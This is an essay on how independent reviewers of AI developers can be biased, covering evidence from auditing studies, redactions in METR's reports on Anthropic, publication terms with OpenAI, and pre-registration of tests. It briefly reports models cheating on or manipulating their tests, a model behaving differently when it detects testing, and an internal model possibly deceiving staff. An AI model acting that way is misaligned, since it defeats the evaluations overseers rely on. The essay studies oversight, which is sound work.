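For the same reason, a hired reviewer's criticism of an AI developer deserves more weight than its praise. Apollo's advice against deploying the early version of Claude Opus 4 is an example. But there are exceptions. An auditor could threaten a plant with a bad report to get more money, and a reviewer may have a grudge or an investor who also backs a rival developer. A reviewer can also include a few harmless criticisms to look independent. The extra weight should go to findings that the developer would have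 preferred not to see.

### How much payment matters by itself

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a study of factory inspections, comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Clothing brands and other large buyers send auditors to their suppliers to look for violations such as child labour, illegal working hours and blocked fire exits. The study analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, from the records of one of the largest firms that do this work. It compared different audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories could not explain the results.

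Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They also reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before.

These effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat, possibly because the buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. In most cases the factory does not seem to have chosen the auditor, so auditors had less to gain from being lenient. If that is right, having the inspected party pay does some harm even when it cannot choose the inspector, but letting it choose does more harm.

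Short and colleagues did not randomise who paid, so something else may have differed between the two kinds of audit. They also had nobody to recheck the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so they could not tell how many violations the auditors missed when the buyer paid. The number may be large. They mention a factory in Pakistan where auditors certified the working conditions weeks before a 2012 fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

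Teams also reported about 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken. Four more courses would therefore roughly offset the effect of having the factory pay. A developer could reasonably prefer a well-trained reviewer that it pays to an untrained one that it doesn't.

Bond ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, are a useful comparison because the same agency worked under both payment systems. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

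When only Moody's charged issuers for bond ratings, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, which saved the issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating, which is consistent with the fees causing the rise.

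Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, interprets the same change as an improvement. An agency with a contract should get more private information from the issuer, and Bonsall found that issuer-paid ratings became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default. The more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher later profits, so on this account S&P had been too pessimistic when it had less information.

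Both studies can be right about their own data, since a rating can become more favourable and more accurate at the same time. Bonsall's evidence seems more important to an investor, who wants to know which companies will default. Jiang and colleagues have better evidence that conflicts of interest affected which ratings rose. Qin and Zhou's later comparison, *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, suggests that who pays does not alone determine how strict or accurate an agency is. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, but S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

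AI developers could use Bonsall's argument to defend paying their reviewers, because a reviewer close to the company learns things that outsiders cannot. But METR gets a good deal of Anthropic's private information without taking a fee, so the benefit Bonsall describes doesn't require payment.

### Auditors who also sell advice

Company auditors often sell their clients other services, such as consulting, much as Accenture does with Anthropic. Regulators have long worried that an auditor will go easy on a client that buys a lot from it. The European Union limits an auditor's fees for such services to 70% of its recent audit fees from the same client.

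Researchers usually test whether large fees make auditors lenient by studying going-concern warnings, in which an auditor states publicly that a company may not survive. Clients hate these warnings, partly because they can scare off lenders and so help cause the company to fail. If large fees do make auditors lenient, the auditors with the largest fees should issue fewer warnings to companies in similar trouble.

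Several good studies have found no such effect. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 American companies in financial distress and found no link between warnings and the auditor's fees for the audit, for other services or in total.

Fear of lawsuits may be what keeps American auditors independent of the clients who pay them. Hope and Langli (2007), in *Auditor Independence in a Private Firm and Low Litigation Risk Setting*, studied auditors of private companies in Norway, where the risk of being sued was low. Norwegian courts had heard 40 cases against auditors in 60 years, and only 12 of these concerned annual accounts and audit reports. Hope and Langli still found no sign that higher fees made auditors less likely to issue warnings, using samples of 17,390 to 433,176 yearly company records, depending on the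 test. They suggest that professional ethics may be part of the reason.

Other studies have found an effect. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange, in *The Effect of Non-Audit Fees and Industry Specialization*, studied 1,791 Australian companies that were in financial difficulty or had received a warning. Auditors who earned more from other services issued fewer warnings, as regulators feared. But they also made fewer mistakes, warning fewer companies that survived and missing fewer that collapsed. The extra work may have taught them more about the client, as accountants have long argued. The paper also reviews earlier studies from the United States, Britain and Australia, whose results are similarly mixed.

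These studies don't show that it is harmless for a client to pay its auditor. The companies studied generally hired and paid their own auditors, and the researchers compared larger fees with smaller ones. That comparison would not detect leniency that came from being hired by the client, whatever the fee. The studies do make it less likely that larger fees buy more leniency, which is some reason not to assume the worst about Accenture because of the size of its other business with Anthropic. But accountants must pass professional examinations and follow written standards, and they can lose their licences. AI evaluation is so young that it has few of these safeguards, so its evaluators have less to deter them from being lenient.

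### The privacy assessments of Facebook

A reviewer can also mislead the public by correctly answering a narrow question. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, required Facebook to get an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. EPIC (2018), an American privacy group, obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 assessment, in which PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness".

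By then, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the personal data of 87 million Facebook users. EPIC's *FOIA Cases* dates the collection to 2014 to 2016, within the periods the assessments covered. Facebook had known about it since 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*.

PwC had based its opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", Facebook's own description of what it did. In letters that EPIC also obtained, Facebook told the FTC that this programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, and that the order limited the assessment to the practices of Facebook, Inc., though it included companies it had bought where it thought this appropriate. PwC could test whether the listed controls worked, but if the list left out a control that users needed, their data could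 leak even though every listed control passed.

PwC's next report, in 2019, was much more critical. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC criticized the privacy training Facebook had to give its employees, among other things. Facebook was still the client, but the scandal had become public and the FTC had reopened its investigation, so PwC knew where to look and that others were investigating too.

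The 2017 result can't be blamed on the fee, because a reviewer paid by the government could have tested the same 61 controls and reached the same conclusion. The closest equivalent in AI is a review of whether a developer followed its own safety framework, since the developer writes the framework and can leave things out. METR also relies on the developer's statements for its checklist of assumptions, but METR decides what goes on the list.

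### What carries over to AI

The engineering colleges could check Gujarat's auditors because pollution is a physical quantity that another team can measure with the same kind of instrument. Another team can also check some findings about AI models. If a reviewer reports that a model refused all of 500 requests for help with hacking, another team can send the same requests to the same version of the model. A developer could let a second reviewer repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests, as the colleges did, and the two reviewers would not have to agree on how dangerous the model is.

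A conclusion such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low" is much harder to check. Researchers have no agreed way to measure that risk, and two careful teams could reach different answers from the same evidence. Bonsall could compare bond ratings with later defaults, and Geiger and colleagues could see which companies collapsed, but reviewers of AI models have no such record for catastrophes. If every review finds a low risk and no catastrophe follows, the reviewers may be excellent, or the models may have been safe regardless. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that a dangerous AI model would pass review.

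Planting faults on purpose would give a rough estimate of how often reviewers find and report faults of that kind. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever commissions an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Similarly, a government could have a model trained with a hidden fault and give it to several reviewers without telling them about the fault. The estimate would not cover faults that nobody has thought of. It could also be too high if reviewers suspected a test and worked harder, just as a review can be misleading if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

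The Gujarat numbers should not be applied directly to AI review, even where the comparison holds. Many auditors in Gujarat sold reports for less than an honest measurement would have cost, whereas METR and Apollo are well known and a false report could ruin them. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to be a stronger check on auditors in a market with a few large firms, though they add that American experience shows it is not enough without a regulator. The 8% difference in factory audits is probably a better guide to how a professional firm behaves. But factory auditors record violations on a checklist, while AI reviewers often have to interpret ambiguous evidence, which leaves more room for unconscious bias.

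For a reviewer that takes no fee, such as METR, the evidence on payment matters less than the evidence on who chooses the reviewer and how familiar the two parties are. METR returns to Anthropic repeatedly, and factory auditors reported 4% fewer violations on a return visit. Anthropic also decides whether to keep working with METR, as a plant in Gujarat could once replace its auditor.

The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they feared the regulator's penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had ordered the water or electricity cut off at least once at about 10% of them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. More accurate audits led the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution, but the share of readings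 within the limit barely changed. If the same holds for AI, a developer that faces no penalty could receive a more honest review and release the model anyway.

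## Who controls what the public learns

An AI developer that ignores its reviewers mostly risks bad publicity, and it has some control over how much of their work the public gets to read.

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR was free to publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. But METR disclosed at the top of the report that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Developers can also limit what the public learns in less visible ways, sometimes before the reviewer has written a draft.

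### From a reviewer's notes to a public report

Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo's team that a system for monitoring models stopped working for a weekend. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it ("attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo would look for the gap in the monitoring records. If the records didn't settle the matter, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the employee's account.

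If OpenAI declined to confirm what the employee said, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Without this right, readers would not know that Apollo had followed a lead it could not confirm. But the terms do not clearly let Apollo repeat what the employee said, so readers might learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something about its monitoring.

The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees can be wrong, particularly about other teams' work, and a formal statement makes the company responsible if the information is false. But the rule may also discourage employees from talking. Apollo can speak freely only to employees on a list OpenAI approved, so when Apollo asks the company to confirm a statement, the company may be able to guess who made it.

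A refusal will be most informative if OpenAI confirms nearly everything else, and will mean little if its lawyers routinely decline out of caution.

If Apollo did find the gap in the records, OpenAI could still ask it to redact confidential details, such as which system failed and what it was monitoring. Apollo's terms do not allow OpenAI to request a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is useful but hard to enforce, because most of what Apollo learns inside OpenAI is confidential, so an unfavourable finding can also qualify for redaction on confidentiality grounds.

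OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. In computer security, researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public, and the same practice makes sense when an assessor finds a new way around a model's safeguards. But even a short delay can push publication past a model's release. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days before the general release, so a two-week delay would have pushed publication to the day after.

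For that evaluation, OpenAI had the stronger power to veto publication. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. OpenAI approved the post even though it reported more cheating by OpenAI's model than METR had found in any comparable public model, so OpenAI does not seem to have used the veto to suppress bad news. Readers still can't tell whether METR left something out because it expected OpenAI to object.

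A veto can also hide the fact that a review took place. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had something close to this power, because for much of the exercise they could drop out without METR telling anyone. A redaction usually leaves a gap that a reviewer can point out, and after a delay the public may still get the full text.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved away from vetoing what embedded evaluators publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot block METR's team there from publishing its conclusions. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently. Both companies kept control over confidential information, and the details differ by reviewer.

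| Reviewer | What it can publish | What the developer can keep out | Other important terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its results and conclusions | Non-public information | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether a finding depends on them |
| Anthropic's other evaluators, such as Accenture and SecureBio | Less than METR | Depends on each evaluator's agreement | They also get less access than METR |
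| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence; unconfirmed statements by staff | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions and say that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement |
| METR at OpenAI | Its own findings | Confidential information | METR's general policy is to disclose redactions that matter |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A report over which it has editorial control | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
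| Goodfire at OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses | Confidential information | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce accepted an especially broad restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models, even if it finds that one was deceiving OpenAI's staff. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could take the matter up. Transluce announced the restriction before it started work, so readers at least know that a reassuring public report will not cover the internal models.

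The terms for Apollo and Transluce let OpenAI "request" redactions, which leaves some doubt about what happens if a reviewer refuses. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. This is better than no appeal, but people at OpenAI or its foundation still decide the outcome.

### What Anthropic redacted in November

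Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. In METR's November assessment, the public got the conclusions but much less of the evidence.

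Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. Most of what METR learned through its unusual access was non-public, so Anthropic could have removed most of what distinguished the report from one an outsider could have written. If these terms become standard, giving reviewers more access will also increase the amount of evidence developers can redact.

Earlier redactions were much smaller. For its sabotage review in March, METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted report, and its review covered the redactions in the public version. According to a later METR review, Anthropic had redacted five passages.

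The process section of METR's November review has a table listing the important evidence METR could discuss and the important evidence it could not. Together, the table and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Readers can use the table to see where a conclusion relies on evidence they cannot read. METR also described the important redactions in its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, which it published the same day.

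The table is less helpful for redactions that METR says are hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information. In those cases, readers may learn little more than that METR saw something important.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because competitors could have copied what was making Anthropic faster if METR had published the details. There is also a safety argument for secrecy, since people who worry that AI is advancing too quickly should not want every company to learn how to speed up.

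To judge METR's conclusions, readers need evidence about why Anthropic is getting faster. But the most informative evidence is often the most commercially sensitive, so Anthropic could redact most of it without intending to mislead.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports a response by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

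The same article describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report gave different impressions of the speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

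The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. It is hard to see how a competitor could have benefited from knowing the estimate was nearly 2. Anthropic did let METR publish the comparison three months later, which shows how a reviewer who reads both versions can help the public.

### What readers can check

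Readers can check whether METR's reasoning follows from the evidence it published and compare its results with public test scores for released models. They can also see that METR was uncertain, because it gave a wide range for its main estimate and disclosed that its team was not unanimous.

The public has to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence contained and how much weight it deserved, which requires trusting METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what it showed overall. Another honest and competent team could have reached a different estimate from the same material.

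Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as having observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic redacted material on this point. The strength of that finding depends on how well METR searched for bottlenecks, so readers would especially want to know where it looked. Mowshowitz also writes that the report led many people to expect faster progress in AI, which means they changed their minds partly because of evidence they could not see.

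In a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with the conclusions of METR's report. This agreement is some reassurance, since Anthropic knows its own data better than anyone, but it is not independent confirmation, because Anthropic supplied the evidence and chose what to redact.

Readers also can't assume that METR published its finding against Anthropic's wishes. A reviewer's criticism usually deserves more weight than its praise, but "Anthropic is speeding up" could be either. The finding supports Amodei's public call to slow the industry down. It could also have impressed investors, since METR did this work while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

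### Why redactions make independence more important

Other experts have a good chance of noticing when a reviewer has been too lenient if they can see all the evidence. If they can see none of it, the reader has to trust the reviewer's judgment.

Suppose a reviewer reports that a risk is low, and a reader had previously thought this as likely as not. To keep the calculation simple, assume that an unbiased reviewer is always right and that a biased one always reports a low risk. When all the evidence is public, other experts expose 90% of the false reassurances. They expose 45% when the developer redacts half of the evidence, and none when it redacts everything. If *q* is the chance that the reviewer is biased and *c* is the share of false reassurances that experts expose, then:

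probability that an unexposed reassurance is true = 1 / (1 + *q*(1 − *c*))

| Chance that the reviewer is biased | All evidence public | Half redacted | All redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.5% | 97% | 95% |
| 20% | 98% | 90% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% | 78% | 67% |

The reader's trust in the reviewer hardly matters when all the evidence is public, because the top and bottom rows differ by less than 5 percentage points. The gap grows to nearly 30 points when the developer has redacted everything. Nobody knows the real values of *q* and *c* for any AI review, but the pattern does not depend on the particular values used here.

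METR's ties to Anthropic matter more for the November assessment than for its May review, which described the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey in enough detail for readers to judge them. One of the evaluators on the November assessment had been discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed this and also disclosed that some evidence was redacted, but readers cannot see that evidence, so they cannot check whether the job talks affected METR's reading of it.

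### Saying what the public evidence supports

A reviewer can reduce the problem without revealing secrets by stating what it would conclude from the public evidence alone. METR did something similar in May, when it wrote that it would probably disagree with one conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report, though it accepted that conclusion for other reasons. After a review with heavy redactions, METR could give one estimate based on everything it saw and another based only on what readers can see. A large gap would show that readers were relying a lot on METR.

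This is more useful than disclosing only that a redaction matters, because readers would still not know whether the missing evidence made the reviewer more or less worried. Sometimes the second estimate could itself reveal a secret. In those cases, a developer might accept a vaguer statement, such as that the redacted evidence raised METR's estimate.

### Letting someone else read the full text

A second reviewer could read the unredacted report and publish whether it agrees. Most of METR's own staff can't do this because METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames (METR, 2026). This is a sensible way to protect a developer's secrets, but it means few people even inside METR can catch a mistake.

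If two reviewers each had a 20% chance of being biased, and their biases were unrelated, the chance that both were biased would be 4%. The real chance would be higher, because many AI reviewers share donors, friends and former employers. A second reviewer from another field, such as a university statistician, might know less about AI but have fewer of the same ties. The developer could limit the risk of leaks by showing this reviewer only a random sample of the redacted evidence.

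A government could also read the full text, and British politicians have tried to get it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about METR's report. White replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information because the material was highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

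Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI.

Byrne's argument seems right but incomplete. Anthropic says it worries that other developers would learn its secrets, though a committee could receive a confidential copy without their seeing it. The company might still fear a leak, or a stream of similar requests from other parliaments. Politicians are also poorly placed to judge ambiguous data on AI training. The UK AI Security Institute would be a better judge because it has technical staff and already works with Anthropic on model safety and security. It could tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions without sharing the details.

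METR has suggested sharing some information about risk only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. It also acknowledges that disclosure rules could give developers a reason to avoid looking for risks. To prevent this, the rules would also have to specify what developers must measure.

### Publishing the evidence later

Readers with confidential access can check one judgement, but they don't help other researchers improve their methods. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it must rely on opaque judgement. To work out how to measure acceleration properly, researchers will eventually need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

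A developer could agree in advance to release the evidence after a fixed period, such as a year. Many commercial secrets lose value quickly because AI companies replace their best models within months. The agreement would need exceptions for secrets that stay sensitive longer, including security weaknesses and training methods still in use. Someone other than the developer should approve these exceptions, since the developer could otherwise use them to withhold all the evidence.

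The reviewer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report on the first day. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different hash. When the full report came out, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the text.

If the evidence were kept secret at first and released later, it would arrive too late for people deciding whether to trust or use the current models. But the reviewer would know from the start that other experts would check its work, so it would have a strong reason to be careful even while the evidence was secret.

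## What is gained by fixing the criteria before the results

A published hash can show that nobody altered a report after the reviewer finished it. A hash of the test plan, published before testing starts, can also show that nobody changed the pass mark after seeing the results. Researchers call it pre-registration when they record a study's questions, methods and pass marks before they know the results.

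Pre-registration leaves a biased reviewer with fewer choices to make after seeing the results, though it doesn't make the reviewer any more independent of the developer. If METR had decided beforehand how to count cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it would have had one main time-horizon estimate instead of three.

### Writing the plan

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model cannot break into well-defended software without human help. Before anyone tests this, the developer and the reviewer would write down:

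- the claim, including what counts as "well-defended" and as "human help";
- the model version, here the release candidate with its filters switched off;
- the test, here 40 programs that the reviewer has chosen and kept secret;
- the amount of elicitation, here three experienced testers with standard hacking tools for ten working days;
- the pass mark, here a success rate below 10% on programs of this kind;
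- the treatment of uncertainty, here that the upper end of the 95% interval must be below 10%, and not only the observed rate;
- the consequence of failure, here a delay until stronger safeguards have passed a test of their own.

The rule about uncertainty can decide the result. If the model broke into 2 of the 40 programs, the observed rate would be 5%, which looks like a pass. But with so few programs the true rate could be as high as about 15%, so the model would fail. It could pass only by breaking into none of them. A developer that works this out in advance may pay for a bigger test.

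The developer and the reviewer deposit the plan with someone else, such as a government institute or a public registry. They can publish a hash of any part that has to stay secret, such as the list of programs. The plan should also list the results the developer has already seen, because developers usually test their models before a reviewer arrives. A developer that knows its model scores 8% can propose a maximum passing score of 10% with little risk of failing.

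Plans sometimes have to change, for instance when the developer replaces the checkpoint on the fourth day. The reviewer should then report what changed, when, why and at whose request. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR disclosed some changes of this kind in their October review of Anthropic's August risk report. They said that while Anthropic was checking the draft, they had clarified some wording and improved part of their method but had changed no conclusions.

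A reviewer with a plan can still follow up on surprises, as long as the reader knows which findings came from the plan. *Registering Study Analysis Plans (SAPs) Before Dissecting Your Data* argues that registration helps researchers distinguish tests of a prediction from exploration of the data. Exploration matters a great deal in AI reviews. For example, METR did not need a prior hypothesis to notice that o3 was manipulating its tests.

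### The abuses that a plan exposes

A changed threshold is the easiest abuse to spot. If the plan sets the pass mark at 10% and the final report uses 15%, anyone who has both documents can ask why it changed.

Selective reporting is harder to detect without a plan, because outsiders don't know how many tests the developer ran. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports only the best result, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of reporting a pass and falsely reassuring the public.

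An analysis can also be dropped before it produces a result. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the change, but if it hadn't, only a plan deposited elsewhere would have shown that the check had been planned.

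Stopping a test early is a particular danger when the developer benefits if the test finds nothing. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 1% of attempts, a tester who stops after 50 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no success. After 500 attempts, the chance is below 1%. Fixing the number of attempts in advance keeps the tester from stopping while the results still favor the developer.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

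Medical researchers have the longest experience with registration. The American government opened a public register of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared results from before and after that change, using all 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

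This is roughly what one would expect if researchers had previously measured several outcomes and emphasised whichever came out best. But this was not an experiment. Nobody randomly chose which trials to register, and other things changed over the same decades. Ordinary heart treatment improved, which left new drugs less room to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that industry co-sponsorship made no difference to the results, so placebo use and co-sponsorship are less likely explanations.

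By contrast, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that published trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug equally often whether or not they had been registered. This contradicted the paper's hypothesis that registered trials would do so less often, and the result held after adjusting for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. One explanation the paper suggests is that researchers registered early the trials they expected to go well.

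Registration may also fail because nobody checks the report against the plan. In a 2004 study, An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared the original protocols of 102 Danish trials with the published papers. In 62% of the trials, researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. Of the 49 researchers who answered a survey about unreported outcomes, 42 denied that there were any, despite clear evidence that there were.

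In the COMPare project (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared the outcomes reported for 67 trials in five leading medical journals with those specified in advance, and found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58. They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published only 23. Registration is also often late, and a plan filed after a trial has started cannot show that the criteria came first. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* reports that researchers had registered in advance about 59% of the trials it covered.

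Psychologists have tried a stricter version, the registered report. A journal's reviewers assess the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but 44% of the registered reports. The researchers who used registered reports chose the format themselves, and many of them were repeating earlier studies, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a 96% success rate almost certainly means that some tests are going unreported.

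For AI reviews, this suggests that depositing a plan achieves little unless someone compares it with the report and the developer and reviewer have agreed to publish regardless of the outcome. The reviewer is a poor choice to make that comparison because it would be checking its own work.

### Pre-registration in AI so far

Some AI evaluations already set their criteria in advance. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a pre-registered randomised trial with 153 participants to test whether AI models help novices with laboratory work related to viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of participants with AI completed the core steps of the work, which was the main outcome, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

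The researchers also pooled the separate tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were consistent with no effect. Someone could have published only the first result to reassure the public, or only the second to alarm it. Registration lets readers see which test was planned.

That trial concerned models already in use. Full plans deposited with an outsider before a release decision seem rare or non-existent so far, but partial versions exist. Before it had any results, Apollo published the four claims it will assess at OpenAI. Safety frameworks also set criteria in advance, and one of Anthropic's thresholds includes a number, so it is a good case for seeing how much specifying a number settles.

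### What Anthropic's twofold threshold measures

People often describe this threshold as a doubling in the speed of research, but it concerns how fast AI models improve. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

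- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI;
- automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of this doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate therefore means a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in one year, not 18. Anthropic also warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

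The warning is necessary, because people have measured AI's effect on Anthropic in several ways and come up with very different numbers.

| Measure | Increase | Is it what the threshold measures? |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor per day, spring 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8 times | No |
| Kwa's estimate of each researcher's output, from coding agents alone | More than 2 times | No |
| Staff's own estimates of how much faster they worked in October | About 12 times | No |
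| METR's estimate of growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Nearly, but with a different baseline |

Kwa (2026) derived the estimate of researchers' output from Anthropic's figure for code, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa works at METR, where some colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

These numbers can all be right, because researchers must speed up much more than progress does, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Computing power also drives progress, so doubling the pace of progress through better algorithms alone would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the required increase in labour is the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. New ideas also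 get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses that doubling the pace of progress today takes about a tenfold increase in labour, close to what Anthropic's staff reported.

A developer that could choose its measure after seeing the results could report a speed-up of less than 2 or one of 12. The same problem arises when a medical trial switches its primary outcome, and Anthropic's definition mostly prevents it.

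But the definition has changed. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels: the ability to fully automate entry-level research and the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling". The table of thresholds in version 3.4 has no separate level for entry-level research, though Anthropic notes there that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. Models would have reached the lower level first. There may have been good reasons to drop it, but doing so removed a warning as Anthropic's models were getting closer to triggering it.

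### The August report and METR's reply

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assessed its models as of July 15. The strongest was Model 2, which was unreleased. To judge whether Model 2 could replace the research staff, Anthropic tested how often a model could find the underlying cause of real problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its staff would score about 85%.

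This comes close to a registered pass mark. But the same report introduced the test and gave both the mark and the scores, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic chose the mark before seeing the scores. The mark will be more useful for the next model if Anthropic keeps the same problems. It had already removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, and removing more would change what 85% means.

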